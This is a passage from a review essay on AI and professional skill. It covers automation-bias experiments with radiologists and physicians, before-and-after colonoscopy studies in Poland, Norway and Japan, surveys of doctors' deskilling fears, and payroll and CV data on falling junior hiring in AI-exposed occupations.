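After 7 to 14 days, all participants judge new claims without AI. Trattner's main measure is the difference in accuracy between groups on this delayed test. Trattner also measures how much the AI helps at the time of use, with a test soon after practice in which AI access is randomized for each participant and claim.

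In an invented example from Trattner, people are right 70% of the time on the delayed test after practising with AI, 70% after practising without it and 60% after no practice, and the AI adds 20 points whenever it is on. People learned as much from practising with AI as from ordinary practice, although comparing their scores with the AI on and off might suggest that they had become dependent on it. If the AI group had scored 62% instead, they would still have learned a little, but would have missed most of what ordinary practice teaches. Researchers need both comparison groups to tell these cases apart, and most of the experiments so far had only one.

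For a professional tool, Trattner recommends testing the professionals who would use it. Radiologists could practise with software that marks a scan before or after they record their own reading, and then read new scans alone. Two weeks is a short time compared with a career, and Trattner suggests later follow-ups for tools that people will use repeatedly. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) models how practice at checking turns into lasting skill, but tests the model only in simulation. It focuses on judgement months after practice and on topics that people never practised. For example, someone who has learned to ask whether a trial studied the right people should notice that results from trained athletes do not show whether a sports drink helps people who rarely exercise.

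Judging new claims without AI help is not quite the same as catching an AI's errors, since wrong advice can mislead even experts. To test whether people catch errors, Trattner recommends making some of the AI's advice wrong, on both easy and hard claims, and reporting separately how people respond to right and wrong advice. In a hospital, this would mean planting errors in the software's readings of past scans and comparing how many each group of residents finds.

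## Experiments on whether experts catch AI errors

Several research teams have already tested professionals roughly as Trattner recommends, by counting how often they accept wrong AI advice. They need to plant errors because a doctor's agreement with correct advice does not show whether the doctor checked it or copied it. A low score on the planted errors does not prove that the advice did harm, because those cases might be hard for anyone. The most informative studies therefore also have the same people judge the same cases without AI.

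### How much experience protects

In the best-known experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each image came with a suggested rating that the researchers presented as an AI system's but had simulated themselves. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The sizes of these two sets of images come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the radiologists' society that published the study.

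| Radiologists' experience | Number | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82% | 46% |

When the AI was wrong, the most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 46% of the time, more than twice as often as the least experienced. The 46% is a rough estimate because the most experienced group had only five people.

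When the AI was right, the three groups did almost equally well, so a hospital could not tell from those cases which of its radiologists could catch an error. If the AI were wrong in one case in a hundred and the percentages in the table still held, the overall accuracy of the least and most experienced groups would differ by less than three percentage points, and a hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would see little reason to pay for experience.

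Dratsch and colleagues had no readings without AI, so some of the gap between the two columns may reflect how much the correct suggestions helped. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* did include such readings. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, both with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers called 63% of these scans unremarkable without AI and only 23% with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 60% to 47%, and very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Experience seems to have fully protected readers from the AI's errors in this experiment, though each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

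Experience gave much less protection when the AI missed something. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten readers from the British breast screening programme as they read 60 mammograms with and without AI. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports that the AI had missed the cancer in 14 of these cases and raised a false alarm in another 14. The median reader found 71% of the cancers the AI had missed when reading without AI, but only 39% when reading with it. With AI, the readers' eyes also stopped slightly less often on these images, which Taib and colleagues take as a sign that the readers searched less thoroughly.

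The same readers correctly cleared 39% of the false-alarm images with AI and 21% without it. The low figure without AI suggests that these images misled people as well as the software.

As with the lung scan, an expert can inspect and dismiss a false mark, but catching a missed cancer takes a full search. A suggested BI-RADS rating is also hard to check, because the radiologist has to rate the image again. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, proposes that AI helps most where a doctor can easily check its output, but notes that nobody has tested this directly. Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, cites evidence that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. It also reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often than specialists do.

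### Doctors trained to question AI

Training people to be sceptical of AI would be quicker than giving them fifteen years of experience. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written descriptions, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT.

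Three doctors who did not know which group a physician was in scored the diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed ones 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference in the 2025 preprint was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These figures cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the correct recommendations helped both groups equally, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases where they appeared.

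The trial shows that bad advice can still mislead physicians after a 20-hour course. As Sánchez points out, it cannot show whether the course helped, because it had no untrained group. It also had no group working without AI, so some of the 14 points may come from good advice that the physicians given flawed recommendations did not get.

In a 2026 follow-up with 72 physicians, Qazi and colleagues added a cue about accuracy and a colour-coded warning to the AI's advice, and scores rose by 7.6 percentage points. This gain is useful for patients but does not show that the physicians' own judgement improved. The warning came from other AI models, so a physician could do better by trusting the advice less whenever it appeared. The warning would not protect against a mistake that all the models shared.

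Some of this deference is not specific to AI. Sánchez describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues (2021) in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. A colleague's second opinion can therefore mislead a doctor too, although a colleague's errors are less likely to repeat across thousands of patients.

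### Whether an explanation helps

Developers often propose having AI systems explain their answers so that experts can find the flaw when an answer is wrong. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. Each radiologist was randomly assigned to work alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output, in which the errors were GPT-4's own.

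| GPT-4's output | Followed it when its diagnosis was right | Followed it when its diagnosis was wrong | Accuracy compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% | +5.0 points (could be chance) |
| Five diagnoses, ranked, with short reasons | 75–88% | 63–80% | +2.5 points (could be chance) |
| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% | +12.2 points |

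The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists evaluate the AI's answer, but it mainly made them more willing to accept correct diagnoses. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw hardly any explanation. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it produced reasoning (80% of cases, against 75%).

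Doctors were most likely to adopt GPT-4's errors when it gave a ranked list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five possibilities looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. But GPT-4 was wrong on only four to seven of the 20 cases in each format, and those cases differed between formats, so the wrong answers in the lists may have been more believable. The advantage of showing reasoning was no longer detectable among cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. Reasoning still had an advantage in a separate analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's accuracy.

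*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found no benefit from showing physicians the AI's reasoning. Twenty-eight physicians at a Chinese hospital each diagnosed five patients with rare blood diseases, first alone, then with ChatGPT's ten suggestions, and then with its reasoning as well. When the correct disease was missing from the list, the physicians seldom improved, and the reasoning made no difference. A list without the right answer could hardly have helped them, so this is weak evidence that the advice was misleading. Blood specialists did clearly better than other physicians before seeing the list, but there was no detectable difference afterwards, so the specialists' extra skill no longer showed in the results, as in Dratsch's experiment.

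Explanations marked on the image may work better. *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI assisted mammography interpretation* describes a simulation in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. When the AI's suggestions were deliberately wrong, automation bias occurred in 36% of cases, and highlighting the areas behind the AI's rating cut this to about 17%. The highlighting may have helped because radiologists could check whether anything was there. The least experienced radiologists were again the most susceptible.

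Neither Spitzer's team nor Qazi's varied time pressure. The radiologists had no time limit, and the physicians had more than twelve minutes per case, which is more than they would have in a busy clinic. An explanation that takes several minutes to check may be of little use to someone who has only one minute.

### Rejecting good advice

Someone who ignored the AI would pass every test with planted errors, but would not benefit from its correct answers. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Shaoshan Liu, 2026) reanalysed five public datasets covering 1,074 people, including experiments in which participants answered, saw the AI's advice and then answered again. In a dermatology experiment, misleading advice reduced accuracy from 51.0% to 43.9%, even though participants had already given an answer. In an art experiment, the people who best withstood misleading advice tended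 to do worse when the advice was correct, so their resistance was at least partly a general reluctance to use AI rather than an ability to recognise its errors.

Experts may be particularly prone to undervaluing good advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier research in which experts discounted even superior advice, while novices followed poor advice too readily. It also cites a finding that experienced radiologists who dismiss AI advice are more likely to reach a wrong diagnosis.

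*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found a similar pattern among teams in a question-answering contest. Bad AI advice misled teams in only 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer, and they missed 3.9% of their chances to benefit from good advice. Skill at answering questions did not predict skill at using AI. Some strong teams rejected too much good advice, some weak teams accepted too much bad advice, and teams in the middle struck the best balance. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to take up correct advice 64.5% of the time. An expert who consults several AI systems can therefore become more confident in a mistake.

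### When errors are rare

The AI was wrong in 30% of Dratsch's test cases and half of Qazi's flawed set, and nearly half of Taib's mammograms had a missed cancer or a false alarm. Sánchez notes that such rates are far above those of systems in clinical use. No patient could be harmed in these experiments, and physicians who work from a written description cannot examine the patient or ask more questions. These conditions could bias the results in either direction. People may be less careful when nothing is at stake, but frequent errors should make them more suspicious than they are at work.

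Older research on monitoring suggests that rare errors are harder to catch. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) reports from this research that people become less likely to detect a signal as it gets rarer and as they spend longer watching for it, and that they check an automated system less as it fails less often. One AI user interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) described this change: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

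Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people check the work of an AI coding agent, which sometimes produced a hidden defect and sometimes failed visibly. Right after a visible failure, participants found and fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases. When the agent had completed one task correctly in between, they did so in 1 of 11 cases. The samples are small, but the results suggest that alertness after a failure can fade very quickly. Participants were often highly confident when they missed a defect.

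The rarity of AI errors also causes trouble for a checker who never loses concentration. Suppose a doctor reads every scan independently and disagrees with the AI in 90% of the cases where it is wrong and 20% of the cases where it is right.

| Per 1,000 scans | AI wrong in 30% | AI wrong in 1% |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors | 300 | 10 |
| Disagreements where the AI is wrong | 270 | 9 |
| Disagreements where the AI is right | 140 | 198 |
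| Chance that a disagreement reveals an AI error | 66% | 4% |

With the more accurate AI, the doctor would have to investigate 23 disagreements to find one AI error. A doctor who has learned that the AI is usually right has good reason to stop investigating, and then all ten errors get through. That is still fewer than the 30 that an attentive doctor would miss with the less accurate AI. Patients can therefore be safer overall even though the doctor's review no longer protects them.

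A second reader may not solve the problem. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), a paper on people who label AI training data, warns that labelers who all see few examples of a rare event can develop the same bias, so combining their answers corrects less than it should. One argument for planting errors in routine quality control is that they could make mistakes seem less rare.

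An AI system can also get worse after people have learned to trust it. In the chess experiment that Liu reanalysed, the quality of the AI's advice dropped partway through. The players' performance fell sharply, then partly recovered over the next ten trials. In an editorial on Taib's study, quoted by Hall, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced readers used to a good system might overlook a change after a software update. Doctors may also take much longer than the chess players to adapt, because they often never find out whether a diagnosis was right.

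## Studies of doctors before, during and after AI use

Experiments that give doctors wrong AI advice show how they react on a single day. Researchers have to follow doctors at work to find out whether months of using AI weaken their ability to work without it. Most of the direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, because clinics already record how often each doctor finds something.

### Colonoscopy and the adenoma detection rate

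In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel and inspects the lining while withdrawing the tube. The doctor looks for small growths called polyps, especially adenomas, the kind that can slowly turn into cancer. Removing an adenoma during the examination prevents it from becoming cancer. Doctors miss about 22–26% of adenomas, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (Saridakis, Mavroudis and Souglakos, 2026).

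The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. The rate also depends on the patients, since adenomas are more common in men and older people.

AI software for colonoscopy marks suspected polyps on the live video. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which the detection rate was 44.7% with the software and 36.7% without it. Sánchez describes one large trial in which most of the gain was in small adenomas. That trial did not measure whether fewer patients got cancer.

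### The Polish study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. The centres installed polyp-marking software in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial. It came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it.

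In roughly the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they found an adenoma in 145 of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI (22.4%). The difference is 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the two groups of patients were alike, the doctors missed every adenoma in 60 more patients per thousand than before.

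Doctors still found advanced adenomas at a rate of about six per hundred colonoscopies. These adenomas are larger or more abnormal than others and more likely to become cancer. The steady rate is somewhat reassuring for patients, but advanced adenomas are so uncommon that the study could not rule out a fall of nearly half.

#### Rival explanations

All four centres installed the software within three weeks of each other. The study had no comparison centre without it, so anything else that changed between that autumn and winter could look like an effect of AI. Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to get better or worse on their own within a few months. This is reasonable, but it does not rule out a change in patients or working conditions.

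Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before. But the age adjustment only separated patients under 60 from those 60 and over, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients. Zhou considers differences between the patients a major concern even after the adjustment.

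The results with the AI switched on are another reason to suspect that a difference in patients explains the drop in detection. In the later period, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, no better than the 28.4% they had found without it in the autumn. In another trial, the software raised detection by about a fifth, which would have taken 28.4% to about 34%. If the winter patients had fewer adenomas, detection would be lower both with and without AI, as it was. The same pattern could also appear if doctors had become less watchful whether or not they were using the AI.

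Budzyń and colleagues draw a different conclusion from these figures, suggesting that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because their doctors may also have done worse than usual when the software was off. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors working alone in each trial had used AI before.

Workload is harder to assess. The centres did 1,382 of the relevant colonoscopies in the later period, up from 795, and hurried doctors may find less. However, the count covers only diagnostic examinations. The doctors had stopped doing examinations for the screening programme, so their total workload may have risen much less. Data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel would help settle this, but the study has none.

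Zhou also points out that the study doesn't make clear whether the later patients who had colonoscopies without AI were selected at random. The software ran on scheduled days, and whether patients who came for diagnosis were examined with it depended on the day. If staff knew the schedule and booked certain patients on AI days, the patients examined without AI would not be a fair sample.

The decline was very uneven. The rate for the five women doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop small enough that it could be due to chance. The centre with the highest initial rate also had the largest drop. Doctors with high rates may have had more skill to lose, but an unusually high rate over three months is also often partly luck and tends to fall afterwards whatever the doctor does.

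#### Lost skill or less attention

Even if AI caused the whole decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They averaged only about 39 AI-assisted diagnostic colonoscopies each in the period analysed, plus some during a familiarisation period that the study excluded. That seems too few to undo 28 years of experience. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when working without AI, and cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the image when AI was marking polyps, much as Taib's mammogram readers searched less thoroughly.

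In a letter to the journal under the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that doctors shifted their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing more of the bowel lining or deciding which growths matter. They consider this safe as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI fails. The study did not measure those other tasks, so it cannot show whether doctors got better at them. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors describe the study as hypothesis-generating and call for trials to test whether the effect is real.

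### The Norwegian study

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics between November 2021 and June 2025. Six were experienced, with more than 1,000 colonoscopies each, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. Every doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. The outcome was how often, across the 5,013 colonoscopies analysed, the doctor found at least one polyp they judged to be 5 mm or larger, whether or not it was an adenoma.

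| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% of 678 | 39.5% of 651 | 36.3% of 476 |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% of 1,075 | 26.7% of 1,088 | 27.2% of 1,045 |

The inexperienced doctors found clearly more while the AI was on. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a pooled analysis of randomised trials, supports this result. The experienced doctors showed no detectable benefit. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the experienced doctors may have been less willing to use the tool, and some doctors found its sound signal disturbing. Anyone who largely ignored the software would also have been unlikely to lose skill because of it.

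Neither group showed a detectable gain or loss after the AI was withdrawn. The inexperienced doctors' apparent gain, to 36.3%, almost vanished after the analysis accounted for which doctor did each colonoscopy. Three of the seven did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the final phase. Those three had found the fewest polyps at the start, so the final average gives more weight to the better doctors.

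The fixed order of the phases makes the result for inexperienced doctors hard to interpret. Their last colonoscopies in the study took place an average of 17 months after their first. An unchanged result could mean that AI kept them from improving as they otherwise would have over that time, or that they had little left to learn. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which trainees' detection rates stopped rising after their first 300 colonoscopies. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a comparison group that trained without AI.

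The inexperienced doctors also saw different patients in the final phase, who were older (median age 61, compared with 56) and less likely to have inflammatory bowel disease, which was associated with fewer polyps in this study. Both changes should have made polyps easier to find, and the before-and-after comparison did not adjust for them, so it could have missed a small loss of skill. This matters less for the experienced doctors, whose patients had the same median age in both phases.

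### Whether the two studies conflict

| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
| Period | 6 months | About 3½ years |
| When doctors worked without AI | Before it arrived, then on days between AI days | Before it arrived, then after it was withdrawn |
| What they had to find | An adenoma or cancer | A polyp of 5 mm or more |
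| Change in unassisted detection, experienced doctors | 28.4% to 22.4% | 28.3% to 27.2% |

The Norwegian and Polish studies conflict less than they appear to. In the Norwegian study, the margin of error runs from a loss of about 5 percentage points to a gain of about 2 for experienced doctors, and from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 7 for inexperienced doctors. The study could therefore have missed a loss almost as large as the one in the Polish study. A true loss of 2 to 5 points among experienced doctors would fit both studies, although they measured different things.

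The margins of error also don't fully reflect how few doctors took part. Three of the six experienced Norwegian doctors found fewer polyps after using AI, and three found more. One doctor's rate fell from 36% to 28%, and another's rose from 14% to 28%, though the second did only 47 colonoscopies in the final phase. A different six doctors might give a different average.

The Norwegian study could also have missed a loss of skill because Pedersen and colleagues did not count polyps smaller than 5 mm, and AI helps most with small growths. If the Polish doctors were mainly overlooking tiny adenomas, which would fit the steady number of advanced ones, the Norwegian study could not have detected this in Norwegian doctors.

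Pedersen and colleagues explain the difference by timing. The Polish doctors were alternating between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had returned to working alone. If AI only makes doctors less attentive while they are used to having it, they may recover once it is gone. The final phase of the Norwegian study also gave the doctors practice, so the average for that phase could hide a brief loss at the start. Most hospitals that adopt AI will keep it, so the Polish situation is more relevant to a day when the software fails.

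However, a Japanese study tested doctors while AI was in regular use and found no such decline. The *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) summarises its results for 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, in matched groups of patients. In colonoscopies without AI, doctors who started with detection rates of at least 25% kept improving, and the others showed no significant change. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this "a reassuring signal". Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious, because doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, and this could hide some harm from AI.

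Together, the three studies make a large, lasting loss of skill in colonoscopy unlikely, but they don't rule out a modest one. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that more research is needed to confirm that deskilling occurs. None of the studies measured how often doctors using AI find polyps the software misses, which they need to do to check it.

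### Other specialties

Evidence from outside colonoscopy is limited. Sánchez, whose review includes searches up to August 2026, bases the discussion of lost skill on the Polish study and rates its finding as a signal that needs confirmation. Sánchez selected studies by judgement without trying to include them all, so others may exist. Budzyń and colleagues cite a breast imaging experiment in which readers detected less when they expected AI support. The experiment is evidence about attention during a task, not about how years of AI use affect radiologists. In interventional pulmonology, which treats lung disease using instruments passed into the airways and chest, *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* surveys how specialists perceive the risk.

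In *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, a review in orthopaedics, Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues (2026) argue that deskilling becomes a legitimate concern only when machines take over a task completely. Until then, they expect doctors to learn from reviewing the AI's suggestions. Their example is a study in which radiology residents made fewer errors scoring lung disease when they used AI. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors also did better with the AI on, but they had no detectable gain once it was off. Some of the teaching trials with residents did find gains, but those residents were using AI to study.

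The colonoscopy studies also tested software that does one narrow job, while doctors now use AI much more broadly. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a survey in which many physicians used it to review medical literature and make clinical decisions. Missing a polyp is a different error from failing to think of a diagnosis, so the colonoscopy results are a poor guide to how these broader uses will affect doctors' skills.

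### Surveys of doctors' fears

The figure journalists quote most often comes from Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026). In March 2026, the pollster Ipsos surveyed 203 doctors and 152 nurses in the United States, and 77% of the doctors and 70% of the nurses said they were concerned about deskilling. The published question was only "How concerned are you about deskilling?", so a doctor worried solely about trainees could say they were concerned. Scientific American nonetheless described the respondents as worried about losing their own skills. Wolters Kluwer also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells UpToDate, a medical reference that its report names as a trusted source for verifying AI output.

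Of the 1,163 American physicians who answered the question on skills in the American Medical Association's *Physician AI sentiment report* in 2026, 70% were concerned that medical students and residents would lose skills, 40% that their colleagues would, and 28% that they themselves would. Doctors in their first ten years of practice were more likely to worry about their own skills (35%) than those with over thirty years (21%). In another survey, covered by Diagnostic Imaging, 39% of clinicians were concerned about over-reliance on AI and a resulting loss of skills.

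The surveys did not test anyone, so these percentages don't measure a loss of skill. Doctors may be worried because of what they have read, such as news of the Polish study, which came out months before the 2026 surveys. Patients also answered the Wolters Kluwer question, and 68% were concerned, though few could have observed their doctor's skills declining.

A lack of worry is no better as evidence, because people may not notice that they are losing a skill. The accountants in Rinta-Kahila's study discovered what they had forgotten only after their software was gone. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 73% of clinicians were at least somewhat confident that they could tell whether an AI answer was clinically valid without consulting another source. The radiologists who followed wrong advice in experiments might have expressed the same confidence.

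## Employment data on entry to the professions

The colonoscopy studies looked at doctors who had already trained, but employment records can show whether as many people are still entering the occupations that produce experts. Some of the most detailed records come from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use them in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month up to June 2026. They sort occupations into fifths by how far language models could take over or speed up the work.

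Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 at the start). A year earlier, the shortfall was 15%. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers, and total employment in the sample grew by 6%.

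Employment of young people in jobs highly exposed to AI fell mainly because employers hired fewer beginners. Young people already in these jobs left or lost them less often than before. *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, 2026), from the Dallas Federal Reserve, likewise attributes most of the decline to fewer people entering these jobs from outside the workforce, and less of it to layoffs.

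### Comparing jobs within the same firm

The figure that other writers quote most often is 16%, from an earlier version of the payroll study with data to autumn 2025. It came from a stricter comparison. Suppose banks employ many young people in exposed jobs, and banks have a bad year. The raw figures would then show a fall in exposed jobs even if AI had no effect. To remove such shocks, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare jobs inside each firm:

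log(expected employment) = γ(q,t) + α(f,q) + β(f,t)

- f is the firm, q the exposure fifth and t the month.
- β(f,t) absorbs anything that affects the whole firm in that month.
- α(f,q) absorbs the firm's usual mix of jobs.
- γ(q,t) is what remains, the change in fifth q relative to the least exposed fifth.

If the number of young staff at a bank falls from 50 to 45 in the jobs least exposed to AI and from 100 to 80 in the most exposed, the method attributes a 10% fall in both groups to a firm-wide slump. That slump alone would have left 90 young staff in the most exposed jobs. The bank has 80, so the estimated relative fall is 11%. The method cannot remove the effect of a shock to one occupation, such as firms cutting back after hiring too many programmers.

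In the August 2026 version of their paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved the matching of job titles to exposure scores and filled in missing occupation codes. The within-firm estimate for the most exposed jobs fell below the earlier 16%, but the raw gap barely changed.

| Comparison, ages 22–25, to June 2026 | Relative fall in employment |
|---|---|
| Two most exposed fifths against the other three | 19% |
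| Most exposed fifth against least exposed | 18 points |
| The same, adjusted for each occupation's share of graduates | 9 points (borderline) |
| Within firms, most exposed fifth | about 7% |
| Within firms, most exposed fifth, original rules for including firms | about 5% (could be chance) |
| Within firms, second most exposed fifth | about 11% |

The adjustment for education matters most for the supply of checkers, because doctors, lawyers and scientists all work in graduate occupations. Occupations exposed to AI employ many more graduates, so the effect of exposure is hard to separate from whatever else has happened to graduates since the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that AI may also have its effect through education, since language models are good at what colleges teach, and they treat 9 and 18 points as the ends of a range. Among occupations in which over 70% of workers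 have degrees, young people's employment fell overall, and exposure to AI made much less difference.

The payroll sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, which could be due to chance. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, with gaps of more than 20 points in both.

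### Firms that adopt AI

Occupational exposure measures what AI could do in an occupation, whether or not employers use it. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, look for employers that use it. They follow about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms, using online CVs and job advertisements. They count a firm as an adopter once it advertises for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. These adopters were under 4% of the firms in the data but had 16% of the jobs.

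Hosseini and Lichtinger found that junior employment moved in parallel at firms that adopted generative AI and at other firms from 2015 to 2022. It then fell at adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to other firms. Senior employment kept growing faster at adopters, as it had since 2015. The result for juniors was about the same when the researchers compared them with seniors inside each firm, which removes firm-wide shocks. Most of the fall came from slower hiring, and promotions of juniors rose only slightly.

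The decline began in early 2023, before most firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for work they expected AI to take over. If those firms expected too much of AI, they may start hiring again. The method misses firms whose staff use AI without any such advertisement, which probably makes the estimate too small. A 9% fall relative to other firms doesn't mean 9% fewer beginners in the country, because some of those turned away may have found work at firms that had not adopted AI.

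It is less clear whether employers also pay beginners less. Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2025) find in *AI Is Already Eroding Wages* that starting pay in junior posts fell by 6.3% at exposed firms relative to unexposed ones. In the payroll study, exposure has no clear link to young recruits' starting pay. The payroll figures are probably better on this point because they record actual base pay, without bonuses, while Azar and colleagues estimate many salaries with a predictive model.

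### Interest rates, over-hiring and remote work

American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists blamed higher rates for the fall in young people's jobs, while other critics pointed to over-hiring by technology companies, remote work, or a general job market with little hiring or firing.

Interest rates seem to explain little of the gap. The occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction, tend to have low exposure to AI, and adjusting for this sensitivity leaves the 18-point gap unchanged. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) uses US government records, which aren't limited to ADP's customers. In the most exposed combinations of industry and state, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. Tucker attributes up to a quarter of the relative decline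 to monetary policy.

Over-hiring during the pandemic explains part of the decline in young people's employment in the jobs most exposed to AI. Their employment in these jobs rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs by mid-2020, and has since fallen about 30. Roughly 13 of those 30 points reversed the earlier gain. The other 17 came after November 2022, when the gap had already returned to its 2018–2019 level. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find this pattern when they exclude computer occupations or technology firms.

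Remote work is the hardest alternative explanation for the fall in junior hiring to rule out, because the jobs that people can do from home are largely the jobs that AI can help with. Firms may be reluctant to hire beginners who would have nobody working beside them. Lambert and Schindler, using CVs and job advertisements, found that AI exposure no longer predicted the fall once they took remote work into account. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran nearly the same analysis on the payroll data and found the opposite. AI exposure still predicted the fall, while the association with remote work weakened. Nobody has yet explained why the results differ.

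The timing also makes it harder to attribute the whole decline to AI. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues concede that the decline becomes significant only in 2024 once firm-wide shocks are removed, and that other causes probably explain at least part of the earlier fall. Hosseini and Lichtinger find that the decline began a year sooner. There is good evidence that fewer young Americans are entering exposed jobs, but it is still uncertain how much of the fall AI caused.

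### Britain, Germany and their neighbours

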